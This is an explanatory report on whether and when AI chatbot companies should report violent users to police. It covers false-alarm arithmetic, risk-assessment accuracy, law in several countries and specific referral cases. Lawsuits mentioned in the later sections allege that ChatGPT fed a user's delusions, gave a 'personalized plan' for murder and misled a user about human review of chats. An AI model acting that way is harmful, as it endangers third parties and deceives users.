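| 50 users are planning an attack | 36 | 5,000 | 0.7% |
| Software catches every attacker | 400 | 5,000 | 7.4% |
| Software catches half of the attackers | 200 | 5,000 | 3.8% |
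| Software wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 | 360 | 500 | 42% |
| Software wrongly flags 1 in 100 | 360 | 50,000 | 0.7% |
| Reviewers keep every attacker | 450 | 5,000 | 8.3% |
| Reviewers keep 0.1% of false flags | 360 | 500 | 42% |

Precision depends mostly on the base rate and the false-positive rates. The software already catches 90% of attackers, so catching all of them would barely improve precision. Lowering a false-positive rate can help much more, because it can fall tenfold and then tenfold again. But better software would remove the easiest false flags, such as obvious jokes, and the reviewers would probably mistakenly keep a larger share of the harder ones that remained.

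The base rate depends partly on what the company is looking for. Many more people will hit a partner this year than will shoot at strangers, so a system that looks for any serious assault will have higher precision than one that looks only for mass attacks. Pollanen makes a similar point about American defendants awaiting trial, of whom 20–30% are arrested again but only 2–5% for a violent felony. A company that reports a single precision figure for "violence" could therefore have high precision for domestic threats and very low precision for school shootings.

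### Is one false flag in a thousand realistic?

Software probably can't avoid many false alarms if it has to separate violent users from people who merely sound like them. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) measured the errors of software that looks for fraud in conversations. The software wrongly flagged 2.7% of ordinary conversations, and five of 76 innocent conversations (6.6%) written to resemble the start of a scam. Detecting scams is a different problem, and 76 conversations are too few for a precise rate. Still, a 2.7% rate would flag 13.5 million harmless users in the invented example.

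The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per conversation or per user. If the software wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 conversations, a harmless user who has 100 conversations a year has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. In practice, the errors would probably cluster on people like Helen, the hypothetical crime writer, whom the software would flag repeatedly.

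Requiring several warning signs before flagging someone reduces false alarms less than one might expect. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines a system that checks each person for 1,000 signs, where an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 particular signs is about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>. But if *any* 15 of the 1,000 are enough, the system will flag about 226 of every million innocent people, or 113,000 of the chatbot's 500 million users. By the same formula, requiring 20 matches would reduce the rate to about one person in three million. This stricter rule would prevent most false alarms without missing attackers if real attackers matched at least 20 signs, but it would be useless if they typically matched 12.

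False alarms also affect some groups more than others. In an illustration from Pollanen's later paper, two groups are equally violent, but the police watch one more closely, so its harmless members pick up each risk marker 35% of the time instead of 15%. The same ten-marker test is correct for about 64% of the people it flags in the less-watched group and 11% in the other. Something similar could happen to chatbot users who write about violence for ordinary reasons, such as war reporters or survivors of abuse.

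### When a report is worth its cost

A report that is probably wrong can still be worth making, because an attack does much more harm than most mistaken reports. Let *p* be the probability that a user will attack if nobody intervenes, *F* the harm from a false report, *M* the harm from a missed attack, and *e* the share of attacks that a report would prevent.

If the company does nothing, the expected cost is *pM*. If it refers the user, he is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, at a cost of *F*. With probability *p* he is dangerous, and the report still fails to stop him in a share 1 − *e* of such cases. A referral therefore has the lower expected cost when:

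(1 − *p*)*F* + *p*(1 − *e*)*M* < *pM*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *e*)*M* from both sides leaves (1 − *p*)*F* < *peM*. Solving for *p* gives the rule:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *eM*)

Suppose a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a false report, so *M* = 99*F*. If a report always averts the attack, *e* = 1 and the company should refer anyone whose probability of attacking exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If a report averts one attack in ten, *e* = 0.1 and the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%.

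If all the planners in the example would carry out their attacks, the 5,360 people left after review have an average probability of attacking of 6.7%. Reporting all of them would be right if reports worked more than about 14% of the time. But a sensible company would apply the rule to each person, and would report a user who has named a school and bought a rifle before one who has only written a grim story.

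People will disagree about the ratio of 99. Someone who thinks a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false report would accept a threshold of about 1% even if reports rarely worked. The ratio also depends on how the police respond to a report, and *e* may fall as reports increase because officers have less time for each one. The rule leaves out the loss of privacy for the roughly 500,000 harmless people whose conversations reviewers read before anyone considers a referral.

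A probability can be high enough to justify a report to the police but far too low to justify jail. Under American federal law, a judge needs "clear and convincing evidence" to detain a defendant before trial on the ground that they are dangerous. Pollanen cites a survey in which federal judges put that standard at about 75% on average. A referral with a 6.7% chance of being right falls far below it, and a police officer would be making a serious mistake to treat such a referral as proof of danger.

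### How well professionals predict violence

Clinicians and courts often use structured tools that score a person's criminal record, diagnoses and other risk factors. Researchers usually summarise a tool's accuracy with the AUC, the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen violent person than to a randomly chosen non-violent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

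Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, combined 73 samples covering nearly 25,000 people. The tools for predicting violence had a median AUC of 0.72. Of the people these tools rated as moderate or high risk, 41% went on to be violent. Violence was common in these samples, with a median base rate of 32%, and Fazel and colleagues expected a smaller share of flagged people to be violent where violence was rarer.

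Newer research has not found much improvement. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed 50 studies of patients discharged from secure hospitals and found average AUCs of 0.64 to 0.72 for violent reoffending. They rated 49 of the studies at high risk of bias. Sivak, Forsman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, tested the Swedish tool FoVOx on 767 former patients. Its AUC was about 0.7, down from 0.77 when its developers built it. An updated version, FoVOx2, reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on the same patients whose records they had used to build it.

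The AUC does not change when violence becomes rarer, so it is a poor guide to how many alarms will be false. The table below uses likelihood ratios instead. Its last column shows the precision the invented system would have if its reviewers separated attackers from harmless users only as well as each tool separates its own subjects. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use, and its figures come from Pollanen's analysis of Florida defendants.

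| Tool and cut-off | Violent people caught | Others wrongly marked | Likelihood ratio | Precision in the invented example |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Violence tools in Fazel and colleagues' review, moderate or high risk | 92% | 64% | 1.4 | 0.1% |
| COMPAS, high risk | 40% | 9% | 4.3 | 0.4% |
| FoVOx, risk of at least 5% within a year | 70% | 43% | 1.6 | 0.1% |
| FoVOx, risk of at least 20% within a year | 2% | 1% | about 2 | 0.2% |
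| FoVOx2, risk of at least 20% within a year | 23% | 4% | about 6 | 0.5% |
| Invented reviewers | 80% | 1% | 80 | 6.7% |

The stricter FoVOx cut-off wrongly flags almost nobody, but it misses 98% of the people who reoffended. A high referral threshold could likewise produce few false reports while missing most real threats, and a company that tracked only its false reports would wrongly conclude that its system worked well.

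The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tools because most of the people they assess have already committed a crime, so a criminal record does little to tell them apart. Buchanan (2008), in *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients*, explains that this makes any prediction less accurate than it would be in the general population. Many false flags on a chatbot, by contrast, are jokes or fiction that a reviewer can dismiss in seconds. The reviewer must then distinguish among angry, unhappy people who resemble one another, much as a clinician does.

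Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that even health professionals, who know far more about a patient than a reviewer knows about a user, find such judgements difficult. A chat log can contain things that no patient would tell a doctor, which may partly make up for the reviewer's more limited knowledge, but an assumed ratio of 80 for reviewers is still optimistic.

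Predictions about the next day might be more accurate, which would support a threshold based on imminent danger. *Instruments for Short‐Term (24 h) Violence Risk Assessment* describes a tool for adolescents that predicted physical aggression against other people with an AUC of 0.84. But such tools depend on staff who can watch the young person, and aggression in institutions is far more common than attacks by chatbot users. Buchanan also cites reviews in which shorter time limits did not make predictions more accurate, after allowing for base rates.

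For extremist attacks, there is even less evidence. Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, found 20 studies of six tools, including the TRAP-18. None of the studies tested whether a tool could forecast an attack.

### Managing risk without predicting an attack

Threat assessors can fairly reply to these figures that they try to find people who may need attention and reduce the risk, and don't claim to know who will attack. Amman and colleagues describe the TRAP-18 as a way to prioritise cases and manage risk in acute situations. If a school counsellor talks to Jonas, the invented 16-year-old who keeps asking about Columbine, and finds that he is writing a history essay, the false alarm has taken half an hour of their time.

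The cost rule supports this. If an attack is 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary conversation, and a conversation averts one attack in ten, the threshold for having one falls to about a 0.1% chance of an attack. Even the unreviewed flags in the invented example come close to that threshold.

The reply holds when the first response is mild and the person responding can learn more before anyone does something harsher. A counsellor who knows Jonas can do this, and so can a mental health team that visits someone at home and offers help. The reply doesn't hold if a report leads straight to a raid, an arrest or a lasting police record, and a company can't rule out any of these once it has sent a referral.

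Teams that manage risk still have to predict who may become violent. A team that can see 50 people a month has to choose which 50, and each harmless person it chooses may take the place of someone dangerous. The tools may help with that choice, since Fazel and colleagues found that they worked moderately well for guiding treatment and management.

Whether the management then prevents violence is much less certain. *The HCR-20 and violence risk assessment*, a critique of one widely used tool, reports that only one randomised trial had tested whether a tool of this kind reduces violence, and that it found no benefit. One trial of one tool can't settle the question, but it is a reason not to assume that *e* is high.

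Ordinary records won't reveal *e* because, as Ogonah and colleagues point out, a false alarm and a successful intervention look the same afterwards. If an officer talks to Martin, the invented warehouse worker, and he never attacks his supervisor, nobody can tell whether the visit stopped him or he was never going to do it.

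## What the law permits and requires

A company that thinks a 7% chance of an attack justifies a referral still needs legal permission to give the police a private conversation. Whether the law obliges it to report is a separate question, and so is whether it must look for dangerous users at all. American companies that find child sexual abuse images must report them, for instance, but the same statute does not make them search. For talk of violence, the position in December 2026 is roughly this:

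| | May a company report? | Must it report? | Must it search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, in an emergency, and perhaps more freely | No general duty | No |
| Canada | Yes, under exceptions in privacy law | No, though Bill C-34 would add guidelines | No |
| European Union | Yes | Yes, if a chatbot counts as a hosting service and the company already suspects a serious crime | No general duty |
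| United Kingdom | Yes | Only for terrorism | No duty to look for threats in private chats |

### Permission to report in the United States

Section 2702 of Title 18, part of the Stored Communications Act of 1986, prohibits companies that offer electronic communication services to the public from disclosing the contents of stored messages, with some exceptions. Under the emergency exception, (b)(8), a provider may, but does not have to, give messages to a "governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The provider does not need a judge's approval. Because the exception depends on what the provider believes, an honest mistake does not break the law.

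The emergency exception fits Martin, the invented warehouse worker, because his supervisor's next shift could end tonight. It fits the June 2025 account in the Tumbler Ridge case less well. OpenAI's reviewers could have called it an emergency if they thought the user might attack at any time, but if they thought she might become dangerous within a year, they would have had trouble explaining why the report could not wait. This may be one reason OpenAI has kept the word "imminent" while loosening the rest of its threshold.

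The Act defines a governmental entity as a federal, state or local agency in the United States, so the emergency exception does not cover a report sent directly to a foreign police force. A company can avoid this problem by sending the report to the FBI, which can pass it on, as happened in the Brazilian case. OpenAI's promised direct line to Canadian police might need another legal basis, such as the user's consent.

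According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2702*, the attorney general must report to Congress each year the number of accounts from which the Department of Justice received disclosures under the emergency exception. The report must also summarise the reasons for disclosures where the investigation closed without charges. It does not cover disclosures made only to a local sheriff.

All of this assumes that the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people and for companies that store or process their customers' data. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the Act does cover chatbots. She points out that for more than 20 years courts have treated the traffic between a person's browser and a website as electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end. Some courts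 have treated search queries as the contents of communications. She also cites a warrant for ChatGPT data that a federal agent sought under the Act, but concedes that he may just have reused his template for email. *From Prompt to Production*, an article for Colorado lawyers, likewise concludes that the Act probably prevents parties in civil cases from using subpoenas to get chats from OpenAI.

*OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that, in the dispute over sealing the Tumbler Ridge logs, Judge Corley found that OpenAI had shown neither that the Act covers ChatGPT nor that the company itself could not consent to disclosure. The Act allows a message to be disclosed if its intended recipient consents. If ChatGPT users are writing to OpenAI, the company is more like a recipient than a carrier, and the Act does little to stop it from disclosing their messages.

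Corley ruled on a request for secrecy and did not settle whether the Act covers chatbots. If other courts decide that it does not, companies could refer users to the police on weaker evidence, limited mainly by their own privacy policies and state law. Users would also lose the protection of the Act's rules on what the police must obtain before demanding a chat.

### No general duty to report

American law does not generally require a person or company that learns of a planned crime to call the police. The bills of 2026 mostly concern what a chatbot does for the user. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* sorts state and federal proposals under six headings: disclosure, age verification, content safety, harm prevention, data protection and liability. It has no separate heading for reporting users to the police.

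California's PAUSE Act comes closest to addressing violent intent in conversations with AI systems. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, it would require operators of companion chatbots to issue a warning and pause the conversation in response to "credible crisis expressions", which include statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm others. Operators would also have to record these events and, from 2028, report them annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50. The office could learn from these reports how often users talk about hurting others, but it could hardly send police to a particular user's home.

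Ohio's House Bill 524 would penalise developers whose models encourage people to harm themselves or others (*Ohio bill threatens fines for AI chatbots that encourage harm*, 2026). The federal SAFE KIDS Act, which two senators unveiled in June, deals with children's safety, privacy and emotional dependence on chatbots (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). The Ohio bill could have applied to the replies that the Tumbler Ridge families quote, but it would not have required OpenAI to call the police.

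### Why a duty to search could backfire

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government but does not restrict private companies, so OpenAI can scan its users' chats without a warrant and give the police what it finds. But a company that searches because the government told it to may count as the government's agent, and strong encouragement can be enough. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed but did not require railways to carry out, partly because the government had made clear that it wanted the tests and claimed a right to the results. The Court upheld the tests as reasonable, but they concerned railway workers in dangerous jobs, and a search of every citizen's chats would be much harder to defend.

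A law requiring AI companies to scan for violent intent could make attackers harder to convict. If prosecutors charged Martin based on a scan that Congress had required, his lawyer could argue that the scan was a government search, conducted without a warrant or any reason to suspect him, and ask the judge to exclude the chat. The police might still prevent the attack, since they can warn the supervisor whether or not a court would admit the evidence. Courts have mostly accepted companies' voluntary scans for child abuse images as private searches, partly because the law doesn't require companies to search.

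The argument fails if users have no constitutional privacy in their chats. Under the "third-party doctrine", people generally lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for 127 days of a mobile phone's location records, because they revealed so much and because carrying a phone is hardly optional. *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026), a briefing from the US Congress's research service (CRS), found that no federal court appeared to have decided which rule applies to chatbot histories. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, a note from the law firm Perkins Coie, also calls the question open. Users type their chats voluntarily, much as they give information to a bank, but chats resemble location data in how much they reveal about a person's life.

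Human review by the company may also affect what police can read without a warrant. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that an officer needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had matched to known abuse images but that no employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have been more lenient. Under the *Wilson* rule, an officer could read the passages that OpenAI's reviewer had read, but might need a warrant for the rest of the account. This gives companies a legal reason to send the police only selected passages.

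### When a private chat is a crime

The police can visit a user who has broken no law, but prosecutors need an offence, and typing a violent wish to a chatbot often isn't one. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a man who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. It held that prosecutors must prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see his words as threatening violence. It isn't clear that someone who believes no human will read the words has disregarded that risk. A prosecutor could reply that OpenAI has publicly disclosed that its staff read some chats, and the defence could answer that ChatGPT allegedly told Van Rootselaar the opposite.

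An older case, *United States v. Alkhabaz* (1997), raised a similar problem. A Michigan student had exchanged emails with another man about sexual violence against women and girls. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the charges, holding that a threat must be meant to achieve something through intimidation and that the two men were only sharing fantasies. By that reasoning, a fantasy written to a chatbot is even less likely to count as a threat, because the user isn't sending it to another person.

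State laws on threats differ. California's applies only if the speaker intends his words as a threat and the victim feels sustained fear, so Craig, the invented man whose girlfriend left him, would probably not break it until his message reached her. Florida makes it a felony to threaten in writing to kill someone or carry out a mass shooting, if the threat is sent or posted in any way that lets another person see it. Prosecutors there could argue that an OpenAI reviewer counts as another person, but they would still have to prove recklessness.

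The user who told Claude they would bomb Anthropic's headquarters is much easier to charge, because they addressed the company they were threatening. A chat can also be evidence of another crime. If Martin buys a gun and drives to the industrial estate, his conversation may help prove attempted murder. He could not be guilty of conspiring with ChatGPT, because a conspiracy needs a second person.

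### Canada's Bill C-34

Canadian companies can already report some dangerous users. The federal privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA, allows disclosure without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. It also lets a company inform a government institution if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is about to break the law. OpenAI has attributed its decision not to report a user in June 2025 to its own reporting threshold, not to any obstacle in Canadian law.

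The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) on 10 June 2026, four months after the shooting. The bill would set up a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large chatbot services and smaller ones that the government considers a significant risk. Under clause 12, nothing in the law requires an operator to search proactively for harmful content.

Clause 17 would require the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP, what to send and how to send it. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will cause death or serious bodily harm to another person. This is a low standard, because reasonable suspicion in Canadian law requires only a possibility, not the probability needed for reasonable belief, and the company need only suspect a *risk*. The clause does not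 mention imminence, a named target or a stated time. The June 2025 account would very likely have met this standard, as would a great many harmless accounts.

But "should" is weaker than "must", and the Commission can narrow the standard when it writes the guidelines, where it must consider privacy and freedom of expression. Regulations under clause 52 could later create a binding duty. The clause requires chatbot operators to follow any regulations on users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and its wording seems broad enough to allow a rule that makes operators call the police.

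Clause 51 is binding from the start. When a user expresses such an intention, or talks of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available to talk at that moment. Craig's statement that he will kill his former girlfriend would trigger this requirement, but the anonymous questions about a synagogue's doors and busiest hours would not, because they express no intention.

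Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian campaign group, criticizes these provisions in an article for the Epoch Times. He argues that a company cannot identify which conversations to interrupt without monitoring all of them, despite the assurance in clause 12. He expects companies to report doubtful cases to the police because they face penalties of up to 3% of global revenue. He also fears that the police will receive chats they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain.

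Clause 51 does require software to assess every message, but a chatbot already processes every message to answer it. It could therefore offer a crisis line without storing a flag or showing the chat to an employee. The clause provides for referring users to a service without sending their words anywhere. Neilson's fear of over-reporting is more convincing, even though clause 17 only provides for guidelines. A company facing large fines under other parts of the bill may treat the regulator's guidelines as mandatory, and the bill contains no comparable penalty for reporting a harmless user, such as a novelist. Some of the pressure to report would come from the safety plans, which must describe how companies decide to notify the police.

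In *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement tabled in October, Department of Justice Canada acknowledges that the bill affects constitutional rights, including protection against unreasonable search. Schuler reports in *OpenMedia to CHPC* that the digital rights group OpenMedia asked members of parliament in November to build rights protections into the safety plans.

Bill C-34 is still in committee. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), one day of public testimony remained in early December, and the committee will turn to amendments in the new year. The government can use its majority to decide which ones pass. Most of the debate has been about age limits and hate speech, so clause 17 may get less scrutiny than it deserves.

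British Columbia has sued OpenAI without waiting for Parliament to act. The lawsuit asks an American federal court to order changes in how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, and to award damages for costs such as a replacement school, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Unlike guidelines, such an order would bind OpenAI, but every other chatbot company could keep its own threshold.

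### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European Union law already requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act covers crimes that have happened or are likely to happen. Once a company has information that makes it suspect such a crime, it must promptly tell the authorities of the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it cannot identify the country, it can inform Europol or the authorities where it is established. Suspicion of a likely crime is a lower standard than OpenAI's "imminent and credible" risk.

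It is uncertain whether a chatbot is a hosting service, which the Act defines as one that stores information provided by users at their request. ChatGPT stores its users' messages so that they can return to them, which fits the definition reasonably well. Its replies fit the definition badly, because OpenAI's model produces them. A court could decide that Article 18 covers Craig's threat but not the message that ChatGPT drafted for him. Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine would not settle whether Article 18 applies, since that article applies to hosting services.

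If Article 18 applies, the duty to report begins only once the company is aware of something suspicious. Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor users, and the preamble states that the Act gives companies no legal basis for profiling people to discover possible crimes. A company would therefore have to report a credible plan that one of its reviewers had read, but would have nothing to report if it never looked. It is less clear whether a software flag that no employee has opened makes the company aware.

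National law can go further. Section 138 of the German criminal code makes it a crime not to tell the authorities or the intended victim after receiving credible information about a planned murder that can still be prevented. The law applies to ordinary people, so a reviewer in Berlin might be personally required to report a planned murder when a colleague in San Francisco would not be.

Britain has no such general duty. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to withhold information that a person knows or believes might help prevent an act of terrorism, unless they have a reasonable excuse. This offence would not usually apply to information about a school shooting with no political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Data protection law allows companies to share personal data to prevent crime or respond to an emergency, so they may report threats even when they have no duty to do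 so.

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another, according to the regulator, Ofcom. This leaves out some one-to-one chatbots, and in February 2026 the government announced that it would close the gap. But the Act's main duties concern illegal material that users may encounter, so extending them to every chatbot would not by itself require a company to tell the police what a user was planning.

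### The therapist's duty and the claims against OpenAI

The lawsuits against OpenAI draw on a duty that American courts first imposed on therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, decided that he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

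In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by the standards of the profession should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. California has since narrowed the rule by statute to cases in which the patient tells the therapist of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Some other states require a warning, some only permit one, and some have no clear rule.

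OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to users and others by early September 2026, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026). *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, mentions a suit over the death of a Connecticut woman whose son allegedly killed her after ChatGPT fed his delusions. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports on a North Carolina complaint alleging that ChatGPT gave a woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband.

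In its motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI denies having a therapist's "special duty to warn", according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). In the suit over the Florida State University shooting, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

OpenAI's denial is somewhat persuasive. A therapist knows the patient, can ask questions and is trained to interpret the answers, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users whom nobody has examined. If telling ChatGPT something counts as telling OpenAI, the company could be liable for threats that no employee ever saw, and could protect itself only by searching every conversation. But the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a stronger case, because OpenAI's staff had read the June 2025 conversations and closed the account.

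Even if AI companies had owed the same full duty as therapists, it might not have helped the families. California now applies that duty only when there is an identifiable victim, and no public information shows that Van Rootselaar had named one by June 2025. Craig's former girlfriend would easily meet that test. If a court extended *Tarasoff* to AI companies, the ruling would therefore do more for people facing a violent partner than for pupils at a school the attacker has not yet chosen.

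The plaintiffs can also argue that ChatGPT's own replies contributed to the attack. This argument depends less on the therapist's duty, because it concerns what OpenAI's product did rather than what its staff failed to do. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures do not show how many dangerous questions it answered. They may also hurt OpenAI's defence, because a human reviewer might have been expected to notice a user whom the model had refused so often.

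### Did the duty to warn reduce homicides?

Therapists objected to *Tarasoff* from the beginning on the ground that dangerous patients would stop confiding in them. Griffin Edwards, an economist, tested the effect on killings in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). American states adopted their rules at different times and in different forms, so he could compare how homicide changed in states that introduced a mandatory duty with how it changed elsewhere. In simplified form, the model is:

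homicide rate in state *s* and year *t* = state effect + year effect + *β* × mandatory duty + other factors + error

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana having more murders than Vermont, and the year effect accounts for national trends. The coefficient *β* measures the remaining change associated with the duty. Edwards estimated that mandatory laws increased homicides by about 5%. He suggests that some patients avoided treatment or hid violent thoughts, and that some therapists avoided patients who might make them liable.

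The result is a reason not to assume that a duty to report saves lives, but it is weak evidence that such a duty leads to more deaths. States did not adopt their laws at random, and a legislature may act after a notorious killing or while crime is already rising. Homicide also rose and fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s for reasons that varied from place to place, including the crack trade. The model's year effects are the same for every state, so they cannot account for those differences. Econometricians have since shown that this kind of model can give wrong estimates when states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over the years.

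The size of the effect is also hard to believe. In a country with 20,000 homicides a year, 5% is 1,000 deaths, and only a small minority of killers are in therapy beforehand. Edwards used totals for whole states, so he could not observe whether any patient had stayed silent or left treatment.

Chatbot users could react more strongly than patients because they can switch services in minutes. OpenAI says Van Rootselaar complained about the newer version of ChatGPT after a series of cautious replies and wrote that she would use another company's AI. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, although the families allege she was still consulting it on the day of the attack.

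## What happens after a report

Even when the law allows a company to report Martin, the invented warehouse worker, the report still has to reach an officer who can act before Martin's supervisor's next shift ends. OpenAI and Anthropic have both sent reports to the FBI, and Anthropic has also gone directly to the police in San Francisco, where it is based. The FBI has to work out where the user lives and pass the case to a city police department, a sheriff or a foreign police force. Someone there has to read the report, decide how urgent it is and find an officer to send.

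The police may receive much less than the company's reviewers saw. According to Boguslaw in The American Prospect, when Anthropic reported the San Francisco user who claimed to have bought a rifle, it identified him but refused to show officers his messages, citing internal policy. The file on the Florida man whom OpenAI reported contained two months of his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. An officer who has a name but no messages can search police records but has no way to tell whether the person was joking.

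### What the police can do

Officers can file the report and do nothing, or they can check records, call the person under threat and visit the user. If the local force has a threat assessment team, they can ask it to interview the user and keep in touch with him for months. Florida law also lets officers take someone to hospital for an involuntary examination of up to 72 hours if he seems dangerous because of mental illness. To arrest the user, they need good grounds to believe that he has committed a crime.

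More than 20 American states let a court take away a dangerous person's guns for a limited time. In Florida the police apply to a judge, who can order the removal at once and must hold a hearing within 14 days. If the evidence is clear and convincing, the order can then last up to a year. The person need not have committed a crime, so a judge can issue an order when someone's words are alarming but nobody can prove an offence. The order also stops the person from buying more guns legally, but it does little about hidden weapons or knives.

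Wintemute and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme Risk Protection Orders Intended to Prevent Mass Shootings*, described 21 Californian cases in which courts issued such orders against people who had threatened or seemed to be planning a mass shooting. The authorities recovered 52 guns, and none of the threatened shootings had happened when the paper was written. The researchers could not tell how many would have happened without the orders.

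### The Florida man whom OpenAI reported

The fullest public record of a referral concerns a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida. In March 2026 he began telling ChatGPT about the end of a six-month relationship. He went on to describe how he would wait for his former girlfriend in the car park of a sports centre and, if she rejected him, shoot her and then himself (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). He claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns.

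He also wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. 박 dates that message to March, but federal agents did not give the chats to the Palm Beach County sheriff until May. If the date is right, his deadline had passed at least a month before any local officer knew about it. It is unclear how much of the delay occurred at OpenAI and how much at the FBI.

By May he was threatening her family as well. The deputy who read the messages saw repeated rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting, according to 凤凰网. Deputies went to check on the 21-year-old woman. She told them she had ended the relationship by phone because she was afraid to do it in person. He had then pestered her by phone, text and social media, later using app-generated numbers, and had questioned her about a man's comment on one of her TikTok videos. Detectives compared the anonymous messages she had saved with the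 chats and found details that pointed only to him, according to *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026).

Police arrested him that month, and he paid $100,000 bail. In June prosecutors charged him with aggravated stalking, written threats to kill and unlawful use of a communication device, which together carried up to 25 years in prison. He pleaded guilty to all three on 13 August. The judge gave him eight years' probation but withheld a formal finding of guilt, so he has no felony conviction. He must wear a GPS ankle monitor for two years, attend a programme for violent partners, have a mental health evaluation, stay away from weapons and have no contact with the woman.

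The referral led the police to the woman he had been stalking, who already had much of the evidence against him. It may also have prevented a murder, but that is less certain. If he really had no guns, he was further from an attack than his messages suggested, but he knew her routine and could have bought a gun.

### The threats Anthropic reported

At 5:10 on the morning of 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office right then. At 1:07 the next morning, she wrote that this was the last chance and that she had got a new gun that day. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) takes these times from a local report on the arrest records. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, reviewers read them and the company reported her. Deputies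 arrested her at home before the end of the month, at most four days after she mentioned the gun.

She faces up to 15 years in prison for making written threats. She told investigators that she used Claude like a diary. Wilkins does not say whether deputies found a gun. These accounts do not prove that she had started to prepare an attack, although buying a gun would have been a serious step if she had done it.

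A referral can stop an attack announced as immediate only if the attacker hesitates. Anthropic and the sheriff acted fairly quickly, but the woman who announced the attack was still able to write to Claude almost 20 hours later. If she had attacked when she said she would, she would have reached the sheriff's office long before anyone came for her.

In the San Francisco rifle case, Anthropic's delay from Friday afternoon to Tuesday morning would have given a man with a rifle and a target the whole weekend to act. The user told the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, that he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him. Anthropic closed his account. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* quotes a spokesperson who called the case "our safeguards process working as intended".

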